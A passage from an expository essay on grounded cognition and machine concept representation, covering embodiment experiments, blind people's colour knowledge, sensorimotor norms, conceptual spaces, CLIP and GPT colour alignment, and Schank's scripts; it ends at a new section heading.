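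Barsalou left open why attention picks out some features over others, and how the brain judges whether a simulation matches what a person perceives. The second gap makes the theory harder to test, since almost any act of recognition could count as a good enough match.

### Amodal and mixed theories

The main rival theories hold that concepts are amodal, meaning that they are not in the format of any sense. On these theories, the brain converts what it perceives into a separate code and thinks only in that code. The symbol for blue need not resemble the symbol for green more than it resembles the symbol for red, just as the word "blue" is no more like "green" than like "red". Such symbols combine easily into statements, much as Cyc's do. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how the brain makes the conversion or found direct evidence of the symbols. He also saw no reason to add a symbol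 for "dog" if it gets its meaning from a link to memories of dogs, because the memories already supply the meaning.

Many researchers hold mixed views. *Dynamics of language grounding* (Kogan, Birba and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which sensory and motor circuits work together with a system for all kinds of concepts, located mainly towards the front of the temporal lobe. The neuropsychologist Bradford Mahon gives amodal symbols the central role and treats simulation as peripheral. If he is right, motor activity at the word "kick" could regularly accompany the meaning without being part of it, as salivation does with the word "lemon".

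Barsalou (2026), in *Grounded Cognition*, restates his theory and describes Mahon's view as a common compromise. He still sees little compelling evidence for amodal symbols in the brain. But he now says that states of the sensory and motor systems make up concepts "at least significantly", and he lists as an open question whether higher brain areas store abstractions from those states. If they do, the two views differ less than they seem to, because an abstraction that a person can use without reactivating the senses would work much like an amodal symbol, even though it came from experience.

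### Truth, containers and metaphor

Abstract concepts such as democracy and truth are the obvious difficulty for Barsalou, because they don't look like anything. He answers that people also attend to what goes on inside them, including their emotions and acts of comparison. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* describes his treatment of "true". Someone hears that there is a dog on the table, simulates the scene, looks at the table, and finds that the two match. For Barsalou, the experience of a successful match is the basis of the concept. This works well for claims about visible scenes, but it is less clear what someone would simulate and then look at to find it true that there is no largest prime number.

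The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson took a different approach in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). English speakers talk about arguments as if they were fights, with positions to attack and defend, and about prices as if they went up and down. Lakoff and Johnson argued that people also think this way, using concepts rooted in bodily experience to organise concepts that are not. They suggested that people think of more as up because adding things to a pile, or water to a glass, raises the level.

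In later work they traced many of these metaphors to image schemas, which are simple patterns that recur in perception and movement. The container schema has an inside, an outside and a boundary, and children meet it in cups, rooms and their own mouths. It also has a logic that people know from packing bags. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, the coin is in the bag. People could reuse this logic to reason that if apples are fruit and fruit is food, then apples are food. The schema might also explain what Cyc's 14 kinds of "in" have in common, though people would still have to learn that "in" also covers a crack in a cup.

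Metaphors like these are common in English, but they are better evidence about the history of the language than about how people think. A person can find an idea hard to grasp without thinking of hands, and people born blind say "I see what you mean". Experiments could in principle settle the question. *Grounded cognition and the representation of momentum* cites one in which walking slowly made participants perceive someone else as older. Other laboratories have failed to replicate several well-known experiments of this general type, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one result. Barsalou admits in his restatement that neither his side nor the amodal theorists understand abstract concepts well.

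### Action words in the motor cortex

Different parts of the motor cortex, a strip of brain tissue, control different parts of the body. In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller tested whether action words involve the brain areas that control movement. They scanned people as they silently read words for movements of the face, arm or leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The three groups of words activated different parts of the motor and premotor cortex, in or next to the places that became active when people moved their tongue, fingers or feet.

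According to *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions*, Hauk's team concluded that activity in these areas is a correlate of what action words refer to, but a correlate isn't necessarily part of a word's meaning. The paper suggests that the activity may instead help people build a model of the situation a text describes, and have little to do with retrieving what each word means. The location is also uncertain. *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which the area most specific to action concepts lay in the left supramarginal gyrus, which is in the parietal lobe, outside the motor strip.

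*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) describes three possible roles for sensory and motor activity when someone understands a word. The activity might be necessary for understanding, it might help without being necessary, or it might contribute nothing. A brain scan cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it would show activity in all three cases.

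Some researchers have used timing to test whether motor activity is part of understanding a word or only follows it. Kogan and colleagues explain that the first effects of a word's meaning appear about 120 to 200 milliseconds after the word does. Motor activity that starts later could be a result of having understood the word, but activity that starts within that window can hardly be. They cite recordings of the brain's magnetic fields in which action words produced distinctive activity in motor regions after 80 to 200 milliseconds.

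*Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* reports contrary evidence. The experimenters applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex 170, 350 or 500 milliseconds after a verb appeared, to measure how ready it was to move the hand. Verbs for hand actions changed this readiness only at 500 milliseconds. The experimenters concluded that the motor cortex becomes involved after a person has understood the verb.

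Kogan and colleagues accept both sets of findings and think the timing depends on the words and the task. That seems reasonable, but even very early activity only shows that the motor cortex responds soon enough to contribute to understanding. To find out whether it does, researchers have to interfere with the motor system, or study people whose motor system is different, and see whether understanding suffers. Mollo, Pulvermüller and Hauk (2016), two of whom had worked on the 2004 study, wrote in *Movement priming of EEG/MEG brain responses for action-words* that important questions about the motor system's influence on understanding were still unanswered.

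### The action-sentence effect

Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak (2002) used behavioural experiments to test whether the meaning of a sentence affects movement. People judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body to press a button. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described movement away, such as "You handed the pen to Art". If understanding a sentence involves simulating the movement it describes, people should answer faster when their own hand moves in the same direction. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9% of the average response time of about 1.77 seconds. Another experiment gave a similar figure, and the result became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that people draw on bodily experience to understand language.

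Other laboratories then had trouble finding the effect. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in 18 laboratories, in which Glenberg also took part. The team published its methods and analysis plan in advance and agreed that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to be of interest. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they let go and pressed another key, either nearer to the body or farther away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was how long they took to let go.

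After exclusions, 1,278 people remained. No laboratory found a reliable effect. Among the 903 native speakers of English, the average times were as follows:

| | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence towards the body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence away from the body | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

A matching movement made responses one millisecond faster for sentences about movement towards the body and one millisecond slower for sentences about movement away, so there was no overall effect. The statistical analysis estimated the effect to be within about half a percent of zero.

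*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, argues in the theory's defence that the average could hide two real effects, because in almost every laboratory a matching movement sped up one cluster of people and slowed down another. It adds that the task was complicated, since participants had to decide both whether to respond and in which direction. The idea of two opposite effects is worth testing, but the theory would have to predict in advance who will speed up and who will slow down, because otherwise it fits either result. *Sentence-based mental simulations* adds that even a reliable effect might come from the last words people read, such as "to you", and show nothing about how they understand the whole sentence.

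Morey and colleagues had tested one version of one task, and they did not conclude that the whole approach had failed. Other evidence comes from different tasks and from brain imaging. *Embodied Effects in Verb Processing and Learning* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) pooled 37 studies from 2011 to 2025, with 265 results and 12,357 participants. The average difference between conditions that involved the body and conditions that did not was 0.26 standard deviations, which is usually counted as small. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.011 to 0.508, so the data are compatible with almost no effect.

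The detailed results fit the theory badly. Verbs such as "throw" and "kick" should show the strongest effect, but the average effect was significantly different from zero only for abstract verbs such as "choose", not for concrete ones. The amount of movement in a verb's meaning made no detectable difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that abstract verbs may call for richer metaphorical simulation, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

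Their analysis also combines experiments on understanding verbs with experiments on learning them, and the body may well matter more for learning. Kogan and colleagues describe adults who learned words of an unfamiliar language while making gestures that fitted the meanings. They remembered those words better, even after 444 days. Bodily experience helped them learn the words, but they could also have learned them, less well, from a list.

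### When the motor system is damaged or different

Parkinson's disease damages circuits that control movement. If those circuits contribute to the meaning of action words, patients should have particular trouble with such words, and Kogan and colleagues review a good deal of evidence that they do. In one task, patients were slow to recognise action verbs as words but had no difficulty with abstract verbs. They also had trouble with the actions in stories. Other studies found the problem in patients without general mental decline. Before they had any symptoms, people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, another movement disorder, had difficulty with action concepts but not with objects. By contrast, patients with damage towards the back of the brain, in areas important for vision, understood action verbs normally but nouns less well.

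This is better evidence than a brain scan of a healthy reader, because the patients' understanding changes. One study that Kogan and colleagues cite found that stimulating the motor cortex of Parkinson's patients improved their processing of action concepts, and the improvement did not depend on their general thinking or movement. But patients can still recognise words like "kick", even when they are slow to do so. The circuits involved in Parkinson's also do more than control the limbs, so it's hard to be sure that the loss of movement causes the trouble with words.

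Some of the other patient evidence is weaker. According to the review, reading about a hand action speeds up or slows down hand movements in healthy people, but not in people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease. The effect remains in patients who have trouble moving but whose motor circuits in the brain are largely intact, which would suggest that the circuits matter more than the ability to move. These experiments rely on effects closely related to the one that 18 laboratories failed to find, so failing to find them in a small group of patients may mean very little.

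All these adults had learned their words with a working motor system, so children who could never move freely are more informative about development. *Embodied language and early motor restriction* (2026) describes children with a birth injury to the nerves of the arm and children with arthrogryposis, a condition that stiffens the joints from birth. When asked to list words by category, these children produced fewer than others their age, especially words for actions and occupations. They also did worse at matching actions with objects, such as pairing "switching on a light" with a light bulb. Their general vocabulary and grammar were not significantly different.

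The trouble with occupations suggests another explanation, since job names do not refer to arm movements. Children who cannot easily join in everyday activities may also hear and talk about them less. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments with adults born with missing or severely shortened arms. They found that these adults could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm and hand actions about as well as anyone else. The adults had seen such actions all their lives, and had evidently learned by watching what they could not learn by moving.

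### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow but would have no real idea of colour. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues have tested this. In one study, described in the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups inferred that two bananas will probably be the same colour and that two cars may well not be, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants also made this kind of inference about invented objects that nobody had described to them. The science writer Emma Barratt thinks it almost certain that this knowledge comes from language.

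In the earlier study, from 2019, Bedny's team asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed, except about colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so the blind participants could not simply have been remembering descriptions. They seemed to work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Bedny said in Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019) that blind people "infer animal appearance from linguistic communication".

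*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) argues in reply that the way sighted people talk does little to teach typical animal colours. Both claims can be true, because language can convey much that nobody states outright and still leave out a plain fact that everyone takes for granted. It is easy to say that elephants are grey, for example, but people who can see an elephant have little reason to mention it.

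The remaining differences are mostly in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025) notes that both groups in the animal study judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study it describes, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Colour played a smaller part in how they organised these concepts. A preregistered study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), found a similar pattern in gestures. Blind people mimed animals and large objects less often than sighted people did, but the two groups were equally likely to mime objects that people handle.

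Some apparent effects of blindness may instead come from what people are used to noticing. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people agreed least about how similar birds are to one another. But sighted people in industrial societies tend to judge animals by their looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat, so two sighted people might also disagree if one were an ornithologist. In the same study, people born blind had distinct patterns of brain activity for living things, which shows that this specialisation does not require sight.

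The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi explains such findings by proposing that the brain stores knowledge from two sources, one sensory and one based on language and reasoning. In 2020 Bi and colleagues compared how the brains of sighted and blind people represent the colours of familiar things. Some regions were involved only in sighted people, but an area in the left anterior temporal lobe was involved in both groups. Sighted people therefore seem to store the fact that roses are red in a second way that blind people lack. This fits a mixed theory much better than the theory that all concepts are re-enactments. Barsalou could reply that blind people re-enact what they have heard and touched, but if re-enacting a conversation about red counts as grounding the concept of red, his theory no longer explains much about colour.

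Language can even pass on some odd associations of colour. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also thought of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

### Learning from language with a body

Blind people can learn about colour from words, but this doesn't show that a machine can learn about everything from words, because blind people also draw on a great deal of other experience. They know surfaces by touch, and they know from other senses what it is for a property, such as warmth or pitch, to vary. They have handled bananas, ridden in cars, and talked with people who care whether their clothes match. *Haptic Compensation* found signs that touch plays some of the role in their concepts that sight plays in other people's.

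The life of Helen Keller, Goertzel's example, shows how much this background might matter. She could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller later said this was when she understood that things have names. She went on to learn much of what she knew through language, including what she knew about sights and sounds. Her case fits Harnad's account, in which a small vocabulary has to come from the senses and definitions can supply the rest. It also suggests that a few senses and a brief early period of sight and hearing can be enough, though the case of one person with an exceptional teacher cannot establish how brief that period can be.

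The evidence counts against the strong claim that a concept depends on the particular sense or movement it seems to be about. People can have a good concept of colour without sight and of grasping without hands. The evidence is consistent with a weaker claim that sensory and motor experience makes some concepts more detailed and some words easier to learn, and that damage to the motor system can make action words harder to process. Like Madeleine and Keller, the people in these studies all had bodies, so the results cannot show whether concepts need any bodily experience at all.

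## How can the sensory content of a concept be represented?

Static experience, such as how an apple looks or tastes at one moment, is the simplest kind to record for a machine without a body. Researchers have tried to capture it in numbers by asking people to rate words, describing things by their qualities, training programs on captioned pictures, and recording only how similar things seem.

### Rating words by sense and body part

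Sensorimotor norms are average human ratings of how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense and each part of the body. The largest set, *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019), covers 39,707 English words and short phrases. Raters saw one word at a time and scored from 0 to 5 how much they experience the thing by seeing, hearing, touching, tasting or smelling it, or through "sensations inside your body" (interoception), such as hunger and nausea. In a separate task, people scored how much they experience the same things by performing an action with the mouth or throat, the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the torso, or the rest of the head. On average, about 18 people rated each word on the senses and 19 on the actions, and raters agreed well on every scale.

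Averaging the scores gives eleven numbers for each word. *Smells like Teen Spirit* (2022), which uses the norms to study literary style, reports averages for "fluffy" of 4.41 for touch, 3.77 for sight, 0.35 for interoception, 0.29 for taste, and zero for hearing and smell. These six numbers and the five action scores form a vector, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in eleven-dimensional space.

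A single average rating works badly for a word with several meanings, so *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) collected separate ratings for words in particular sentences, such as "He saw the furry bat". A wooden bat would presumably score higher for the hand and arm than the animal would.

The ratings also depend on how researchers word the question. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) asked 291 Mandarin speakers to rate words on the same eleven dimensions. Interoception was the strongest dimension for 39% of the Chinese words, compared with about 4% of the English ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to their sample of words. But their instructions described a score of 5 as "very strong feelings", so some people may have rated how much a word moved them.

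### Measuring the distance between words

The table below gives the Chinese ratings for a food and an abstract noun. The last column gives the average for the 41 words that people rated highest for the hand and arm, instead of the ratings for a single tool.

| | Breakfast | Longing | Average hand word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 3.60 | 1.45 | 2.41 |
| Hearing | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Taste | 4.50 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
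| Smell | 3.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Touch | 2.70 | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| Interoception | 2.95 | 4.15 | 1.92 |
| Foot or leg | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| Hand or arm | 2.65 | 0.85 | 2.85 |
| Mouth or throat | 3.80 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Rest of head | 2.15 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| Torso | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.70 |

Wingfield and Connell (2022), in *Sensorimotor distance*, tried five ways of measuring how far apart two words are and found that cosine distance best matched people's judgements of similarity. For two vectors a and b, it is

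distance(a, b) = 1 − (Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two words' scores on each dimension and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes each word's overall strength, so only the shape of the profile matters. A distance of 0 means the two profiles have the same shape, and a distance of 1 means they have no dimension in common. For "breakfast" and "longing", the top is 35.7 and the bottom is 9.79 × 5.04, which gives a distance of 0.28. The average hand word is 0.21 from "breakfast" and 0.22 from "longing".

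These distances are fairly small, partly because the last column combines 41 words. A single word such as "hammer" would probably be farther away. "Breakfast" and "longing" are also less different than they might seem, since about a third of the numerator in their fraction comes from interoception. This makes sense because people feel both hunger and longing inside the body.

The choice of distance measure affects which concepts count as similar. Straight-line distance, for example, puts "longing" much nearer to the average hand word (3.5) than to "breakfast" (7.1), mainly because "breakfast" scores high on many dimensions.

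Sensorimotor distance captures part of what people mean by similarity. Wingfield and Connell tested it on three collections of human judgements, along with measures based on dictionaries of categories, lists of features, and the contexts in which words appear. The best statistical model for each collection included sensorimotor distance, though it was never the strongest predictor. Sensorimotor distance worked about as well for pairs of abstract words as for pairs of concrete ones. It connects alligators with monsters, which a biological classification would place far apart, but it generally misses associations like bees and honey.

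The ratings also weakly predict how quickly and accurately people recognise Chinese words. Chen and colleagues combined the eleven scores into measures of overall strength and compared these with existing data on word recognition. People were faster to recognise words with stronger ratings. But after allowing for a word's length and how common it is, the best measure explained only another 1.1% of the variation in speed and 2.3% in errors.

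A more basic limitation is that the norms record how strongly people experience a concept through each sense, but not what they sense. Honey and vinegar could both score 5 for taste. In the Lancaster norms, "rainbow" scores 4.68 for sight and "unbudgeted" scores 1.35, and both score zero for every other sense, so the cosine distance between them using the six senses alone is zero. With only these numbers, a machine could infer that people see rainbows, but not that rainbows are curved or have colours.

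### Concepts as regions in a space of qualities

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a richer kind of space in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Its dimensions are qualities, such as sweetness, sourness, brightness and weight. He groups some of them into domains. Colour is a domain with three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and nothing can have a hue without having some brightness. A particular apple is a point in each domain. The concept of an apple is a set of regions, one for the colours apples can have, one for their tastes, one for their shapes, and so on. It also includes the connections between the regions, such as the tendency of green apples to be sour.

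Gärdenfors's central claim is that natural properties are convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two shades are green, for example, any shade between them should be green too. "Green or orange" fails this test, which fits the fact that no ordinary colour word has that meaning.

Convex regions arise if people compare new things with typical examples. Suppose someone remembers one typical shade for each colour word and gives every new shade the name of the closest one. This divides the space into regions, which are all convex if closeness means straight-line distance. The account would also explain how a child can learn a colour word from a few examples, since a few are enough to estimate the typical shade, and the boundaries follow from the typical shades.

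The theory also accounts for why "red" hair is a different colour from a red tomato. Gärdenfors suggests that people shrink the whole colour space to fit the smaller range of colours that hair can have, and that "red" then refers to the corresponding part of that range.

A space like this would let a machine distinguish honey from vinegar, which the norms cannot do if both score 5 for taste. But someone first has to find the right dimensions. That is fairly easy for colour, which scientists have long measured, and much harder for smells, faces or abstract concepts.

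### Putting pictures and words in one space

Engineers can have a neural network learn the dimensions from examples instead of choosing them by hand. The best-known system that does this is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on about 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into an embedding and another that turns text into an embedding of the same length. During training, the networks process many pairs of pictures and captions at once. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the networks so that each picture's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

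The result is a single space in which a photograph of an apple lies near the words "a photo of an apple". To label a new picture, a program can compare it with several phrases and choose the closest. This resembles Gärdenfors's idea of naming a shade after the nearest typical example, except that CLIP's space has hundreds of dimensions, most of which have no obvious meaning.

*Enriching Language Models with Visually-grounded Word Vectors and the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Kennington, 2021) used CLIP to represent individual words. For each of 27,152 words, Kennington downloaded up to 100 pictures from Google and trained a small classifier to distinguish them from randomly chosen pictures. The classifier for "red" learned which features of CLIP's picture embeddings go with red things. Each classifier's 513 parameters then served as the vector for its word. Kennington acknowledges that this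 treats every word as if it referred to something visible, which is clearly wrong for "utopia".

He then gave these vectors and the Lancaster norms to a small language model. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the original model was right 73.0% of the time. The norms alone lowered its score to 70.8%, while the norms and picture vectors together raised it to 79.2%. However, the combination made no difference in a test of ambiguous pronouns. The two sources may complement each other, since the norms cover senses that pictures leave out, but a gain on only one test is weak evidence of that.

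Pictures can supply facts that people rarely state, such as that elephants are grey. But CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so it may discard visual details that captions seldom mention. It also learns nothing directly about an elephant's weight or smell.

### Recording only how alike things are

All these methods describe each item by a list of numbers. Another approach records only how the items relate to one another. For example, a researcher shows people pairs of colours, asks how different the two colours look, and puts the average answers into a table with a row and a column for every colour. This table is called a dissimilarity matrix. It records that red looks more like orange than like blue, without describing red itself.

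This approach allows researchers to compare people with programs whose internal workings are completely different. Suppose people rate the difference between red and orange as 2, between orange and blue as 6, and between red and blue as 7, while a program gives 1, 5 and 7. The numbers differ, but both put the three pairs in the same order. The usual way to compare two matrices, representational similarity analysis, ranks all the pairs in each matrix and calculates how well the rankings agree. If there are m pairs and no ties, and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the correlation is

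ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

In the example every d is 0, so ρ is 1. Unrelated rankings would give a value near 0, and opposite rankings would give −1.

This method assumes that the researcher already knows which items correspond, for example that the program's red corresponds to people's red. It can also give a high score to two matrices that are only roughly similar. If both place all the reds far from all the blues, they may correlate strongly even if they differ on every shade of red.

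### Matching two spaces without labels

The Gromov-Wasserstein method is a stricter test. It removes the labels from both matrices and tries to work out from the distances alone which item in one corresponds to which item in the other. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* gives the formula:

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here D and D′ are the two matrices, and the sum runs over every combination of items i and j from the first and k and l from the second. Γ is a table of proposed matches, in which Γᵢₖ is the degree to which item i corresponds to item k. If the table matches i with k and j with l, the distance between i and j should be about the same as the distance between k and l. The formula adds a penalty for any difference, and the best table has the lowest total penalty.

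Suppose someone removes the colour names from the program's matrix in the example above, leaving only X, Y and Z. X and Y are 7 apart, X and Z are 5 apart, and Y and Z are 1 apart. If red is Y, orange is Z and blue is X, the three differences are 1, 1 and 0, and the penalty is 2 (counting each pair once). Swapping red with blue raises the penalty to 34, but swapping red with orange raises it only to 6. The method therefore confuses neighbouring colours more easily than distant ones.

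With three colours there are only six ways to match them one to one, and a person can check them all. With 93 there are far too many, so a computer starts from many different guesses, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result, though it may still miss the best possible match.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare people with two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated how different the two colours in each pair looked. The models rated the same 93 colours but received each one only as a hex code, a six-character code for a mixture of red, green and blue light. The researchers also calculated distances between the colours in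 two standard colour systems. RGB describes colours by that same mixture of light, and LAB is designed to reflect how different two colours look to people.

The table compares each of these with the people with typical colour vision. The last column gives the number of colours the method matched correctly, and chance would give about one.

| | Correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
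| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

The correlation for LAB is nearly as high as the one for GPT-4, but the method matched only four of LAB's colours correctly, against 85 of GPT-4's. The correlations alone would not have shown this difference. The low RGB score also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply compared the amounts of red, green and blue in the codes. GPT-3.5 did better than its 11 correct matches suggest, since the method mostly paired its colours with similar ones.

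GPT-4 may not have learned from text alone how colours look to people, because its training also included pictures. It was probably also much larger than GPT-3.5, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. When Kawakita and colleagues showed patches of colour to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it matched people slightly less well than the version that received colour codes. The result also concerns an average over hundreds of people. A model could represent how colours relate to one another without seeing any, just as Mary could learn these relations in her black-and-white room.

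Colour may be an unusually favourable case, because people have good words for it and write about it often. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the same method to people's visual judgements of materials and their verbal descriptions of them. The two agreed about broad categories, but the method could not match individual items precisely. If people's descriptions lose this much detail, a model that learns about materials only from descriptions is likely to miss it too.

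### Predicting the norms from text

Collecting ratings is slow, so a program that could estimate them from how people use words would be useful. Two studies from 2026 tested this with embeddings. Chen and colleagues avoided large language models, even though asking a chatbot for ratings would be simpler, because some of these models are trained on pictures and their training data may include published norms.

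Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained a small neural network to predict the eleven ratings from a word's embedding. They used 34,110 entries from the Lancaster norms, with 70% for training and 15% for the final test, and tried three sets of embeddings. With the ratings put on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average profile for every word gave a mean squared error of 0.028. The network reduced this to 0.016 or 0.017, depending on the embeddings. On the original scale from 0 to 5, the typical error fell from about 0.84 points to about 0.64, a clear improvement that still leaves much unexplained.

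Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the network's predictions extended to pronounceable nonsense words generated by a program, such as "sweadles". For each sense or body part, 281 students chose the three words out of seven that fitted best. Their choices correlated with the network's predictions for six of the eleven dimensions, most strongly for interoception (0.73) and hearing (0.69), but not significantly for touch, smell, the foot, the head or the mouth. The researchers excluded nonsense words that were very close to real ones, but some resemblance remained. For example, the network gave "crilollering" the highest possible score for hearing, and the word may well remind English speakers of "hollering".

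Chen and colleagues made similar predictions for 2,859 of their Chinese words. They divided the words into ten groups and predicted the ratings in each group with a simple linear model trained on the other nine. The average rank correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.62. The predictions for "breakfast" were too low for taste (3.04 instead of 4.50) and smell (2.31 instead of 3.90), but the overall shape of the profile was nearly right, with a cosine distance of 0.01 from the human one. The model also recovered part of the structure among the words, as the distances between predicted profiles had a correlation of 0.54 with the distances between human profiles across about four million pairs.

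The two studies seem to disagree about taste and smell. Gupta and colleagues found the smallest errors for these senses and concluded that text captures them well. In the Chinese study, taste and smell had the lowest correlations, with 0.39 for taste compared with 0.78 for sight. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so a program can achieve a small error just by always predicting a number near zero. A rank correlation, by contrast, penalises a program for misordering words like "Tuesday" and "parliament", even though the difference between their taste ratings is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the ratings their model explained, and by that measure it did comparatively well on taste and smell. Text therefore seems to distinguish food from other things quite well, but neither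 study shows that it can distinguish the taste of one food from another.

The average correlation of 0.62 matches the average Chen and colleagues found when they compared their ratings with those from an earlier Chinese study that used the same eleven dimensions. The earlier study covered only 664 nouns, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that text may predict one group's ratings about as well as another group's ratings do.

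In both studies, however, the program needed human ratings before it could make any predictions. The embeddings contained the information, but the English network had to learn from nearly 24,000 rated entries which patterns go with taste and which go with the hand. The norms give only the strength of each sense, so even a perfect prediction would leave out what the breakfast tasted like.

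## How can events that unfold in time be represented?

A breakfast can be a sequence of events in which someone gets up hungry, fries an egg, burns a finger on the pan and eats the egg anyway. Eleven average ratings for the word "breakfast" include none of these events. To represent them, a machine needs a record of what happened in what order, and preferably why. Researchers have written events down as structured stories, filmed them from the participants' point of view, and stored them as sequences of observations and actions from which a program learns to predict what comes next.

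### Scripts

In 1975 Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, wanted programs to understand very short stories. In one, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef for him. The story never introduces the waitress or the chef, but readers know who they are. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank proposed that readers know this because they already have a script for restaurants. A script is a "predetermined causal chain" of what normally happens in a familiar situation, from one participant's point of view.

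The customer's script has roles for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Each scene is a list of basic actions in a small code, in which PTRANS means moving something to another place, ATRANS handing over possession of it, MTRANS passing on information and MBUILD forming a thought. The ordering scene looks like this:

- ATRANS: receive the menu
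- ATTEND: look at it
- MBUILD: decide on an order
- MTRANS: tell the waitress

Each action makes the next one possible. To understand the story about John, a program matches each sentence to a place in the chain and infers the rest, including that he sat down, which the story doesn't mention. His complaint isn't part of the restaurant script, so the program attaches a smaller script for complaining. Scripts can also branch. In a cafeteria the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it, but Schank thought that every version has to include eating and paying.

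A program also needs to know when to start a script. The word "restaurant" usually triggers the restaurant script, but it shouldn't in "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant." Schank's remedy was to list the words that can trigger each script and the contexts in which they do. Dreyfus thought this kind of knowledge about relevance was endless.

Scripts don't help with unfamiliar situations. If John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and goes to get some arsenic, readers understand that he means to poison someone, though they have no script for getting a promotion that way. Schank proposed that people understand such stories through plans, which are general methods of reaching a goal. His example is a hungry bear that is new to its forest. The bear has to find some food, go to it and take it. If another animal controls the food, the bear can ask for it, give a reason, offer a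 favour or a trade, steal it, make threats or use force. Which method it tries depends on factors such as whether the owner wants anything and whether the bear is honest. A reader can use the same list in reverse to infer the bear's goal from its actions.

*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) describes a program called SAM that used scripts in this way. Psychologists took up the idea as a theory of human memory. Bower and colleagues (1979) summarise it as the claim that each person acquires hundreds of scripts, such as those for riding a bus or visiting a dentist, from their own experience and other people's.

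Schank held that people remember particular sequences of events, and that a script forms only after similar sequences have happened often enough. Programs such as SAM were instead given finished scripts, without the experiences that would have formed them. A script written by a programmer is therefore declarative knowledge about events, and it has the same weakness as Cyc's rules, because someone has to think of the variations in advance. Such scripts also contain almost no feeling. The only feelings in the restaurant script are in the customer's reason for going, which is to become less hungry and get some pleasure.

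### Stories from volunteers

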